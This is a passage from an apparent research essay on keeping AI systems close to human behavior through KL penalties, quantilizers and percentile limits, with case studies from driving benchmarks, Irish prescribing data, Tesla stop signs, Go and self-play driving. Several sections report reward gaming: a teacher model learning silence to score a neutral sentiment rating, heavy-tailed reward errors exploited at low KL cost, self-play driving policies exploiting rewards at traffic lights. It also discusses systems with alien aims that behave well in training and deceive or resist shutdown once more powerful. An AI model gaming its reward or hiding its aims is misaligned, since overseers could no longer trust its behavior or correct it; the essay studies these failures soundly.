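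π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model, so the optimal policy preserves human variety among equally good answers. Unequal rewards can have an enormous effect. If one answer earns 2 points more than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of 55 when β is 0.5, and by almost 500 million when β is 0.1.

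Making an event of base probability p certain adds ln(1/p) nats of KL divergence from the base model. For a one-in-a-million behavior, that is only 13.8 nats, so with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the model gains by adopting the behavior for any reward above 1.4 points. Because the penalty grows logarithmically, it barely distinguishes rare behaviors from far rarer ones, and a behavior a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats more.

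A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats from its base distribution, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone gives much weaker protection. The quantilizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000. A policy that uses the full 4.6 nats on that event can make it happen 38% of the time. The KL limit is weaker because it constrains an average over the policy's behavior, while the quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become.

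### When the base model only imitates people

A deeper problem is that the designer wants the system to stay close to trusted people but can only keep it close to a model that imitates them (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*). Suppose the people never lie, but the imitator lies once in 1,000 answers because it is uncertain what they would do. A system that also lies once in 1,000 answers has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

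The gap is largest in new situations. A careful imitator cannot rule out that people would behave differently after an event that has never happened before. For every theory of how people act, there is another that makes the same predictions up to the event, and so fits the records equally well, but then predicts that people will do whatever maximizes the system's reward. An imitator that favors simpler theories gives the second theory less weight only because its description is longer. An extra 20 bits of description reduces the weight by a factor of about a million, which again takes 13.9 nats to overcome. An extra 100 bits takes 69 nats, which is still a small amount over a system's lifetime.

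More training data barely helps, because Cohen and colleagues prove that their bound on this quantity does not depend directly on the amount of data. Extra data matters only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly. The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so it does not show how soon real systems would fail in this way.

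To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Another copy of the base model, Mixtral, played the student. The teacher earned more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation, because a constant penalty had either stopped the teacher from learning or become too small to matter once the teacher found a rewarding strategy.

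With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the judging program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies in the conversation. Starting the silence used most of the nats. Once a conversation contained several empty replies, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher followed this strategy only some of the time.

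The 10-nat budget would allow a behavior with a base probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the policy probably differed more from real people than from the model of them. When GPT-3.5 judged the conversations, it chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

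Empty replies are a mild failure, and the experiment was small. It used six trained teachers, after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little. It still shows why the total divergence matters more than the average per token. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20.

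Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that sometimes asks for help. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any theory of human behavior that remains plausible. If one theory gives replying 70% and waiting 30%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator replies with probability 50%, waits with probability 30%, and asks a person the remaining 20% of the time. As long as the true theory is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something, so a system that stays close to the imitator also stays close to human behavior. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator, and in an unfamiliar situation the system might ask for help constantly.

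### When the reward is sometimes wildly wrong

Even a perfect base model would not make a KL penalty safe against every kind of reward error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of an answer's true usefulness and an error, and shows that whether the penalty works depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

If the base model's chance of producing a reward above t is 1/t², a heavy tail, then rewards above 10,000 occur once in 100 million answers and average 20,000. A policy that produces them once in 2,000 answers raises the average reward by 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.005 nats. The other 1,999 answers are normal, so the policy is almost no more useful despite its much higher measured reward. Targeting even rarer and larger errors can achieve the same increase with a divergence arbitrarily close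 to zero. If rewards instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

If the error instead has a light tail and is independent of usefulness, relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the search found nothing like the catastrophic strategy. These tests covered only two fairly small models, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice.

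The same analysis applies to quantilizers. A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q of actions accepts only those whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors in measured reward are heavy-tailed and independent of usefulness, raising the threshold eventually selects actions for their errors alone, and average usefulness falls back to that of the base distribution. A very small q then multiplies the possible harm without increasing average usefulness.

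*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses rare failures more directly, with a method that lets developers specify an improvement at a chosen percentile of a language model's rewards, such as the worst 5%, instead of only raising the average. The method improved the targeted tails in conversation and programming tasks while maintaining overall performance. The percentiles describe the model's own results, not human behavior, so the method limits bad outcomes without requiring the model to act like a person. However, it identifies bad outcomes by their low reward, so it misses those that a faulty reward scores highly.

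### Human-like actions and other aims

A system can act like a person without having a person's aims. An honest clerk and an ambitious one may file the same accurate reports for years and differ only when a false report would bring a promotion. Neither the records from those years nor a limit computed from them can be used to tell the clerks apart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a stronger version of this worry in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses. They argue that training favors whatever drives happen to produce well-rewarded behavior, and that these drives may be nothing like human ones. A system with such drives could behave well in training but catastrophically once it is more powerful or faces unfamiliar situations.

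Carlsmith considers strange motives plausible but points to some evidence against the most alarming version. Language models learn concepts such as honesty from human text early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Their good behavior has also carried over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar situations. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task.

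Carlsmith also argues that a system can be safe without human-like motives, as long as it rejects certain actions, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, in the situations it actually encounters. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no person would make. This argument supports limiting actions directly, but a system that still aims for a forbidden result may find the nearest strategy the limit allows, much as simulated cars drove at the edge of their comfort limits. Strange motives would also make a system's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and Carlsmith thinks relying on such systems to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.

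An auditor can learn more from patterns across many cases than from any single action. In the ten-step fraud, each step is something one clerk in ten would do. If the other options are equally common, every possible sequence of ten steps is equally rare, so the auditor can learn nothing from one case. But two clerks acting independently would choose the same ten steps only once in ten billion pairs of cases. If a system keeps repeating the same sequence, something other than ordinary human variation is guiding its choices, though the auditor would still have to work out whether the sequence is a fraud or just an efficient way to do the job.

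## Human errors that the limits accept

A percentile limit rejects behavior for being rare, so it removes rare errors and keeps common ones, however serious they are. Suppose a limit at the 99th percentile excludes 1% of human behavior, and a share e of human behavior is wrong. Then at least e − 0.01 of human behavior is both wrong and within the limit. Even if every action it excludes is wrong, the limit removes only one error in 35 when e is 35%.

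Lowering the cut-off to the 65th percentile could remove all the errors, but only if they all fall in the top 35% of measured values. The designer would also need to know that the error rate is 35%, and nobody can learn that from a record of what people did without a separate standard for what counts as an error.

### Excusing whatever the human driver did

Besides the comfort bounds, the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2 checks written rules such as keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights. If the human driver in the recorded scene failed one of these checks, NAVSIM-v2 ignores the planner's failure on the same check. With A as the planner's score on a check and H as the human driver's, the score that counts is 1 if H = 0, and A otherwise. This method compares the planner with a single driver, so it is not a percentile limit. It excuses even a rare error if the recorded driver made it, but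 it excuses common errors far more often.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced the rule in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* because some apparent violations are mistakes in the benchmark's labels and others are sensible maneuvers, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. They also warned that the rule might hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". Other developers have adopted it anyway. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes a version for the open-source system Autoware, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) still uses the rule to evaluate planners.

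Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured how the rule changes a planner's training data. GTRS-Dense is a planner that scores 16,384 candidate paths in each scene and picks one. Its training labels record how each path does on each check. If the human driver scored zero on a check, the labeling software marks every path as passing it.

Guo and colleagues regenerated the labels without the rule for all 103,288 training scenes. The rule had applied in 12,576 of them (12.2%). In 11,237 scenes (10.9%), it erased a distinction between better and worse paths that training would have used. In the other 1,339 scenes where it applied, every path had failed, so there was no distinction to erase. The table shows which checks the drivers failed.

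| Check | Scenes in which the rule applied | Median share of paths that had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 88% |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | Almost 100% |
| Driving direction | 876 | Almost 100% |
| Time to collision | 18 | 100% |
| Collision | 10 | 100% |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0 | None excused |

People didn't necessarily drive badly in every scene counted in the 12.2%. A path fails the lane-keeping check if it stays more than half a metre from the center of the route for two seconds outside an intersection. In 32% of the scenes where the rule erased a lane-keeping distinction, the driver was never more than a metre from the center, which may have been harmless. In 9%, the driver strayed more than 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. Some of those drivers were probably passing an obstacle and others were probably careless, but both kinds of driving are accepted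 under the rule.

The rule also excuses much larger deviations than the driver made. The driver's greatest distance from the center had a median of 1.43 metres, compared with 6.09 metres for the excused paths, and 85% of those paths strayed further than the driver in the same scene. Most of the excused paths still failed another check. About 66% left the drivable area, which the rule never excused because no recorded driver had done it. A simple improvement would be to excuse a path only if it strays no further from the center than the driver did. The 85% that strayed further would then fail this check again, but a planner could still steer around a parked van.

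The planner learned less about lane-keeping in scenes where the rule had applied. In ordinary test scenes, it typically ranked a path that stayed in its lane above one that didn't 98% of the time. In scenes where the driver had failed the lane-keeping check, it did so only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Guo and colleagues then trained the planner for another 300 steps, using either the published labels or the restored ones, and repeated this three times. They scored the results with the rule switched off. In test scenes where the driver had failed a check, the restored labels raised the lane-keeping score by 2.5 to 3.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 points elsewhere. But in the same scenes, the score for how consistent the plans were from one moment to the next fell by 6.3 to 7.6 points. The overall score did not clearly change. The retraining was brief and started from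 a planner that had already learned from the excused labels, so training from scratch could have a larger effect.

The rule can also distort the evaluation. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a numerical fault that, in one software setup, sent the simulated car kilometers off the road even when it was replaying the human driver's path. The human driver therefore appeared to fail in almost every scene, and the rule excused every planner. A planner that drove straight ahead and ignored all other traffic scored 79.6, ahead of the human driver's 74.0. When the researchers calculated the motion in a way that avoided the fault, the planner scored 13.3 and the human driver 88.9. The rankings returned to normal even with the rule still on, which shows that the fault was the cause. But the rule did not distinguish a human driver who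 had a good reason for failing from one who made a mistake, or from one who appeared to fail only because of the software.

### Inappropriate prescriptions in Ireland

Common errors can fall within a true percentile limit just as easily. *Prescriber variation in potentially inappropriate prescribing in older populations in Ireland* (Cahir, Fahey and colleagues, 2014) examined the 2007 prescriptions of 1,938 family doctors to about 338,000 patients aged 70 or over. It used 30 criteria from STOPP, a list of prescriptions that older people should usually avoid, such as a long-acting benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) taken for more than a month.

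The median doctor gave at least one inappropriate prescription to 35% of older patients. The 5th percentile was 13% and the 95th was 65%. If a designer limited prescribing software to the 95th percentile, the software could prescribe inappropriately to almost two thirds of older patients and still count as normal.

Correcting only the outliers would achieve little. Suppose the 5% of doctors with the highest rates average 80%, all doctors have equally many patients, and a limit brings that group down to 65%. The national average then falls by 0.75 percentage points. If every doctor instead wrote 10% fewer of these prescriptions, it would fall by about 3.5 points. Cahir and colleagues likewise conclude that all doctors need to improve to reduce the problem.

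Adjusting the limit to the patient helps with many other problems but could make this one worse. Only 3% of patients with no repeat prescriptions received a potentially inappropriate drug, but 70% of those taking ten or more classes of drug did. After Cahir and colleagues adjusted for such differences between patients, most of the remaining variation between doctors could have been due to chance. A limit that adjusts for the number of drugs would therefore accept the highest error rate for the patients taking the most drugs, who also face the greatest risk of harmful interactions.

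The researchers had no diagnoses and could infer only some of them from other drugs, so some of these prescriptions were surely right for the patient. The true error rate may be well below 35%, but it would have to be much lower before a limit at the 95th or 99th percentile could catch most of the errors.

### Rolling through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla released driving software that let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The owner had to enable the function, and the car used it only on roads with limits of 30 mph or less, when it had a clear view and detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla met twice in January 2022 with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and then agreed to disable the function, according to the agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by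 the function.

Many people drive the same way. For NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, reporters filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five intersections with stop signs. About 24% stopped fully, nearly 71% rolled through and 5.5% did not stop at all. The recall report doesn't link Tesla's 5.6 mph to any percentile, but a limit at the 95th percentile of speed at these stop signs would have excluded few drivers other than those who made no attempt to stop.

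A lower cut-off could forbid the correct behavior. Notebookcheck reports that during a demonstration of later software, Tesla staff said that only 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop. If only 0.5% of stops were complete, limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles of speed would exclude zero, so a car that obeyed the law would violate them. The 0.5% figure is far below the 24% in Connecticut, perhaps because it counts only drivers who stop fully every time.

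There is a case for letting automated cars roll through stop signs. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* found many rolling stops in Los Angeles and suggested using such data to make automated cars behave more like people, partly so that other drivers don't run into the back of them. A car travelling at 5.6 mph that brakes at 4.41 m/s² also stops within about 0.7 metres. The main danger is anything the software has failed to detect. A full stop gives it more time to detect a cyclist, while Tesla's conditions for rolling relied on it having already detected everyone. Rolling stops could also become more common if other drivers copied the cars, much as higher speed limits can raise the speeds on which engineers base later limits.

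A year later, regulators again listed incomplete stops among the problems in a recall of 362,758 Teslas (Fortune, 2023). Tesla then demonstrated a version that learned from videos of human driving. Elon Musk said that this version had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, according to InsideEVs. A system trained this way will learn to roll through stop signs unless its developers select or add enough examples of full stops. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that by December 2025 the agency was investigating whether Tesla's software broke traffic laws, including by responding wrongly to signs and signals.

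### Custom and reasonable care

Courts have long had to decide whether following common practice is careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. The owners had not supplied working radios, which would have let the crews hear the storm warnings, and few other tug owners supplied them either. Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owners because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. He treated common practice as evidence of what care required, but held that courts make the final decision.

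In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State applied similar reasoning to doctors. A patient in her early thirties had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors had not tested for. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held her doctors liable anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. If a test cost $5, finding one case would cost about $125,000, which is arguably a fair price for preventing blindness. A designer can compare harm and benefit in the same way to choose a cut-off.

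*Helling* is an exception to how courts have traditionally treated medicine, which is to let professional custom define due care, largely because judges and juries know less about treatment than doctors do. Designers can reasonably defer to custom too where they have no better evidence, as with rarely used drug doses. That reasoning is much weaker for stop signs and the STOPP criteria, because experts or lawmakers have already said what people should do.

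Ordinary ideas of reasonableness don't match common practice either. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that the amounts people consider reasonable for various things tend to fall between the amounts they consider average and ideal. For inappropriate prescriptions, the ideal rate is close to zero and the median is 35%. If people judge prescribing the same way, a reasonable rate is below 35%, and a limit at the 95th percentile is nearly double that figure.

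Designers can use a limit to prevent only the worst behavior if the system's reward measures the error in question and encourages the system to do better than average. A reward for saving time would instead encourage a car to roll through every stop sign at the highest speed the limit allows.

### Careful people as the reference population

The main reply to the objection is to compute the limits from people who make fewer errors, which can make a large difference. In slides from the Federal Highway Administration, based on a small sample of 79, more experienced drivers had a 71% chance of stopping fully at a stop sign, compared with 8% for less experienced ones. But the experienced drivers still failed to stop fully 29% of the time, so a limit at their 99th percentile would allow rolling through stop signs. To exclude an error with such a limit, a designer needs a reference population that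 makes the error less than 1% of the time.

Such people may be hard to find. In the same slides, drivers who said they rarely or never rolled through stop signs were no less likely than the others to do so. Selecting drivers by their observed behavior at stop signs would work better. But the designer would then be using the written rule to choose the drivers, and could apply it directly to the car instead.

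Regulators have instead used an imaginary good driver as the standard. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid harm at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The UN rules on automated driving adopted in June 2026 use the same standard. This standard is stricter than a percentile of ordinary drivers, and it does not excuse an error just because many people make it. To test a system against it, someone still has to choose numbers for how quickly the imaginary driver reacts and how hard they brake.

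Regulation 157 includes two computer models of a competent and careful driver as guidance on which collisions a person could have prevented. When another car cuts in, the simulated driver in the first model does not respond until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the center of its lane. The driver then brakes 1.15 seconds later, at up to 7.6 m/s², if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model predicts both cars' movements and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s².

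In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a study of American drivers. They removed each driver's braking from the recording, kept the car at its earlier speed, and used the model to determine when the car braked. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

| | First model | Second model |
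|---|---|---|
| Cases in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Compared with the human driver | Later in 27 cases | Earlier in 28 cases |
| Median difference in braking time | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed because it always takes 1.15 seconds to react, however fast the other car moves. A car moving sideways at 2 m/s covers 2.3 metres in that time, enough to put much of it in the next lane. In all three crashes, the other car changed lanes quickly. The second model sometimes braked for small movements that most people would ignore, and once reacted to a car two lanes away.

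The human drivers had an advantage in this comparison. The researchers sampled only near-crashes, so every driver had avoided a collision, and they excluded cases in which distraction had contributed. But crashes made up less than 1% of the cut-ins they sampled from, so leaving crashes out probably made little difference. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and nobody had selected them for skill. A model of a competent and careful driver should do at least as well as these drivers did.

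Both kinds of mistake matter for approving cars. A regulator relying on the first model could excuse a crash as unpreventable when an ordinary driver would have avoided it. With the second, it could demand that a car anticipate dangers no person would notice in time. That demand might still improve safety, but it would no longer be a human standard. The study does show that a model described as careful still needs to be tested in emergencies, but its 38 cases, all cut-ins on American roads, cannot show how often either mistake would occur.

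### Selecting records by their outcomes

Designers could also keep only the records that ended well, which avoids having to decide in advance who is careful. This works poorly when bad outcomes are rare. At Michigan's rate of three crashes per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has about a 3.5% chance of crashing that year, and someone twice as dangerous has about a 7% chance. Suppose a tenth of drivers are twice as dangerous as the rest. Removing everyone who crashed lowers the more dangerous group's share only from 10% to 9.7%.

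Near-crashes and other warning signs are more common, so they can identify risky drivers sooner. But screening removes only the errors it measures. Guo and colleagues explain that NAVSIM's developers had already screened their training scenes by how well the human drivers scored on the benchmark's first version. That score included collisions, time to collision and staying on the drivable area, but not lane keeping or traffic lights. In the screened data, drivers failed the three older checks in at most 28 scenes and the two newer ones in thousands. The screening probably explains part of this gap, but there are no counts from before the screening for comparison. Drivers may also collide less often than they drift out of their lane.

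Outcomes also depend on luck. A driver who rolls through an empty intersection without looking gets through safely, and so does one who looks carefully. A designer could tell them apart with enough records of what each driver looked at, but not from records of speed and position alone.

### Adding written rules

The most reliable way to exclude a known common error is to forbid it directly. After Tesla disabled rolling stops, it no longer mattered how many people roll through stop signs. Prescribing software could likewise check prescriptions against the STOPP criteria separately, regardless of the range it learned from doctors. A percentile limit would then only have to catch unusual behavior that no rule covers.

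Written rules fail in different places than percentile limits do. Wei and colleagues point out that without NAVSIM's forgiveness rule, strict scoring can give zero even to the human driver's own path in busy scenes. Guo and colleagues found 1,589 training scenes in which all 16,384 paths failed at least one of the most serious checks once the labels no longer excused any failures. If those checks were hard limits, the planner would have no permitted path in such a scene, even though the human driver got through it.

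In a third version of the labels, Guo and colleagues left a check out of the training wherever the driver had failed it, instead of marking every path as a pass. This treats the driver's violation as a reason to doubt the check, but not as proof that any path is acceptable. The planner's lane keeping improved by 0.2 to 0.3 points across all test scenes, less than with the restored labels, and its consistency did not clearly get worse. However, there was no clear improvement in the scenes where the driver had failed a check.

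Human reviewers could settle many of the doubtful cases. At a minute each, reviewing all 12,576 scenes would take about 210 hours, which is manageable for a benchmark that many research groups use. A reviewer could correct the label if the map was wrong, leave the violation in place if the driver was careless, and write an exception if the driver had a good reason. An exception might, for example, let a car cross the center line to pass a stationary obstacle when the opposite lane is clear. It would apply to every planner in that situation, including in scenes where the recorded driver waited.

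## Improvements that the limits forbid

Percentile limits exclude better methods that no one has thought of yet along with blunders, because both are rare. A written rule can forbid an error that most people make, but nobody can write an exception for a method that is still unknown. Suppose the limits were set at the 5th and 95th percentiles of inappropriate prescribing by Irish doctors, which are 13% and 65% of older patients. Software that prescribed inappropriately for only 5% of these patients would violate the limits, as would software that did so for 70%.

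A designer can easily spot and remove a lower cut-off on errors. The harder cases are actions that look strange by any measure but turn out to be best.

### Move 37

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because hardly any human would have played it. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo learned from thousands of expert games before playing against versions of itself. Its policy network proposed moves, and another neural network predicted the winner. Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that the policy network estimated the chance of a human playing the 37th move at about 1 in 10,000.

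A limit that forbade moves with a human probability below 0.1% would have excluded Move 37, which had a probability of 0.01%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.999 would also have excluded it, unless Move 37 and all the less likely moves had a combined probability above 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have played the move at most 1% of the time. To play it reliably, the quantilizer would have needed q = 0.0001, which allows expected harm of up to 10,000 times the human level.

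AlphaGo used human probabilities as a soft limit instead. Its search favored moves that people were likely to play, but it could still choose an unlikely move if the resulting positions looked good enough.

This was safe because Go has exact rules and a clear score. AlphaGo could work through the consequences of a strange move, and the worst possible result was a lost game. A hospital that tries a strange dose may wait weeks for an unclear result, and a mistake harms the patient.

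In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) presents Move 37 as a sign that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. But the move is famous because it worked. Most moves that an expert would play once in 10,000 games are probably bad, and a program that can't reliably evaluate them would play better with the limit than without it. How much a limit hurts performance therefore depends on how well the system can check its own unusual ideas.

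### Driving with and without human data

In driving, researchers have measured what a system gains and loses by staying near human behavior. They use self-play, in which one policy controls every car in a simulated scene and so learns by driving among copies of itself. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, compared self-play with and without a penalty for departing from human driving. The only reward was one point for reaching a destination within eight seconds. To build the penalty, they trained an imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained the policy to minimize

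0.94 · L + 0.06 · KL(τ‖π),

where L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, τ is the imitator's probability for each action and π is the policy's. The table gives the results in 10,000 scenes that the policies had not seen in training.

| | Self-play alone | Self-play with the human penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal among copies of itself | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Collided among copies of itself | 8.9% | 6.4% |
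| Reached the goal among recorded human drivers | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| Collided among recorded human drivers | 27.3% | 14.7% |
| Left the road among recorded human drivers | 7.0% | 9.3% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions with recorded drivers and barely reduced performance among copies. In the training scenes, both policies reached about 93% of their goals among copies, and average displacement from the human driver's recorded path fell from 1.32 to 0.54 with the penalty. The policy with the penalty left the road more often, though, probably because it copied some of the imitator's mistakes. The imitator alone reached only 44% of its goals among recorded drivers in the new scenes, so a hard limit that held the policy to the imitator's usual actions could have reduced performance much more.

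The form of the penalty helps explain how the policy could improve so much on the imitator. KL(τ‖π) averages over the actions people would take, so it mainly penalizes a policy for giving up human actions, not for adding new ones. Suppose the policy takes an action that people never take half the time, which halves the probability of every other action. The penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If the policy takes the new action 99% of the time, the penalty is 4.6 nats. The KL penalty common in language models averages over the model's own actions, and it would be infinite in both cases. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's version therefore leaves more room for both improvements and new mistakes.

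*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in a simulator, Gigaflow, in under ten days of training. It then beat the best specialized system on each of three benchmarks, including nuPlan, and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. They also found its driving realistic when they compared it with human driving.

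Gigaflow shows that a system can learn to drive well without human records, but its designers supplied some of what those records would have taught it. They wrote a reward that penalized running red lights and exceeding set limits on acceleration and jerk. Others have had trouble repeating the result. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an August 2026 study that built on Gigaflow's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia, reports that its policies exploited the reward at traffic lights, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to make way.

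*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 1,000 scenes with heavy interaction. A self-play policy scored 59 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of policy, but 37 among recorded human drivers. Recorded drivers cannot make way for anyone, which caused part of the drop and also hurt rule-based planners. But a planner trained to imitate people scored higher among recorded drivers (38) than among the policy-driven cars (34), so the self-play policy's unfamiliarity with human driving probably explains some of the drop.

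In a larger experiment, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained each policy on about 63 years of simulated driving. Among recorded drivers, the policy trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Adding a penalty based on 30 minutes of human data lowered the rate to 0.7% and raised the realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. More human data did not raise the score further. An imitator trained on 52 days of driving was the most realistic, at 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

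The penalty had drawbacks here too. The share of cars that left the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the share that completed their trip safely barely changed (96.7% without human data, 96.8% with it). The average trip also took longer, 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. The policy without the penalty was better on speed, but it drove through narrow gaps, and 23% of the collisions it caused involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for the policy with the penalty. Few other road users would consider that better driving. None of these experiments identified a driving equivalent of Move 37, a maneuver that people avoid but that would leave everyone better off.

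### Better results from ordinary actions

Robotaxis already drive more safely than people on real roads. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. By the company's analysis, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. It counts about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries and estimates that human drivers would have had about 58.

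The estimate for human drivers assumes that 32% of their injury crashes never reach police records. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from a safety institute that US insurers fund, counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that this was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, though Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. The evidence covers only the roads where Waymo operates, which Quartz (2026) describes as pre-mapped and urban.

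These figures describe results and do not show that Waymo's cars ever do anything a person would not. A car can crash less often than people without a single unusual maneuver if it never gets tired and always looks in every direction. Suppose a driver at 50 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to react to an obstacle, while software takes 0.5 seconds. If the software brakes at 4.41 m/s², the 99th percentile in the cut-in data, it stops within 29 metres. To stop in the same distance, the driver would have to brake at about 12 m/s², far more than a dry road allows. A cap on braking at that percentile would still allow the software's stop, but a two-sided limit on reaction time would forbid the faster reaction that makes it safer.

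To estimate how much safety Waymo's cars would lose if they were limited to the range of human driving, researchers would have to find the moments when the cars left that range, then simulate what would have happened if they had stayed inside it. Researchers could not make this estimate from crash totals alone.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 it expected for human drivers. They were in 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind, 48% fewer than the expected 169. These rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those it expects for human drivers. The counts don't show which vehicle hit which. A car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, and that may explain all of the smaller reduction, but some drivers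 may also not expect a robotaxi to brake when it does.

### Predictability as a reason for limits

Surprising others can help a Go player win but may cause a crash on the road. *SPACeR* (2025) trains policies to stay close to a large model of human driving, and warns that policies built only to maximize reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

Collisions with recorded drivers are weak evidence for this because recorded drivers cannot react. A lower collision rate shows that the policy anticipates people better, but doesn't show whether people would anticipate the policy better. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with people who could react. The researchers first had 96 participants play 3,456 rounds of a game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other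 a car, and both want to cross the same spot. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50, and a collision leaves the car's player with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

The researchers trained a network to estimate, at each moment, the probabilities of the three possible outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the car goes first, or they collide. They measured unpredictability as

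h = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ.

h is 1.58 bits if the three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.57 bits if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. In the best rounds h fell quickly, while in rounds that ended in a collision it stayed high until late. That pattern is partly built in, since a collision happens only if neither player has clearly given way. Successful pairs also differed in that one player insisted while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position usually went first.

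Yang and colleagues wrote these three principles into the instructions for language models, then trained a small, fast policy to copy one model's decisions in live games with people. Human-AI pairs scored 43% higher than pairs of humans, and nearly four times as high as pairs whose AI had received only a description of the task. An agent told only to avoid risk did almost as well. By the published comparisons, pairs with this agent scored about 28% higher than human pairs, so much of the gain probably came from avoiding heavily penalized collisions.

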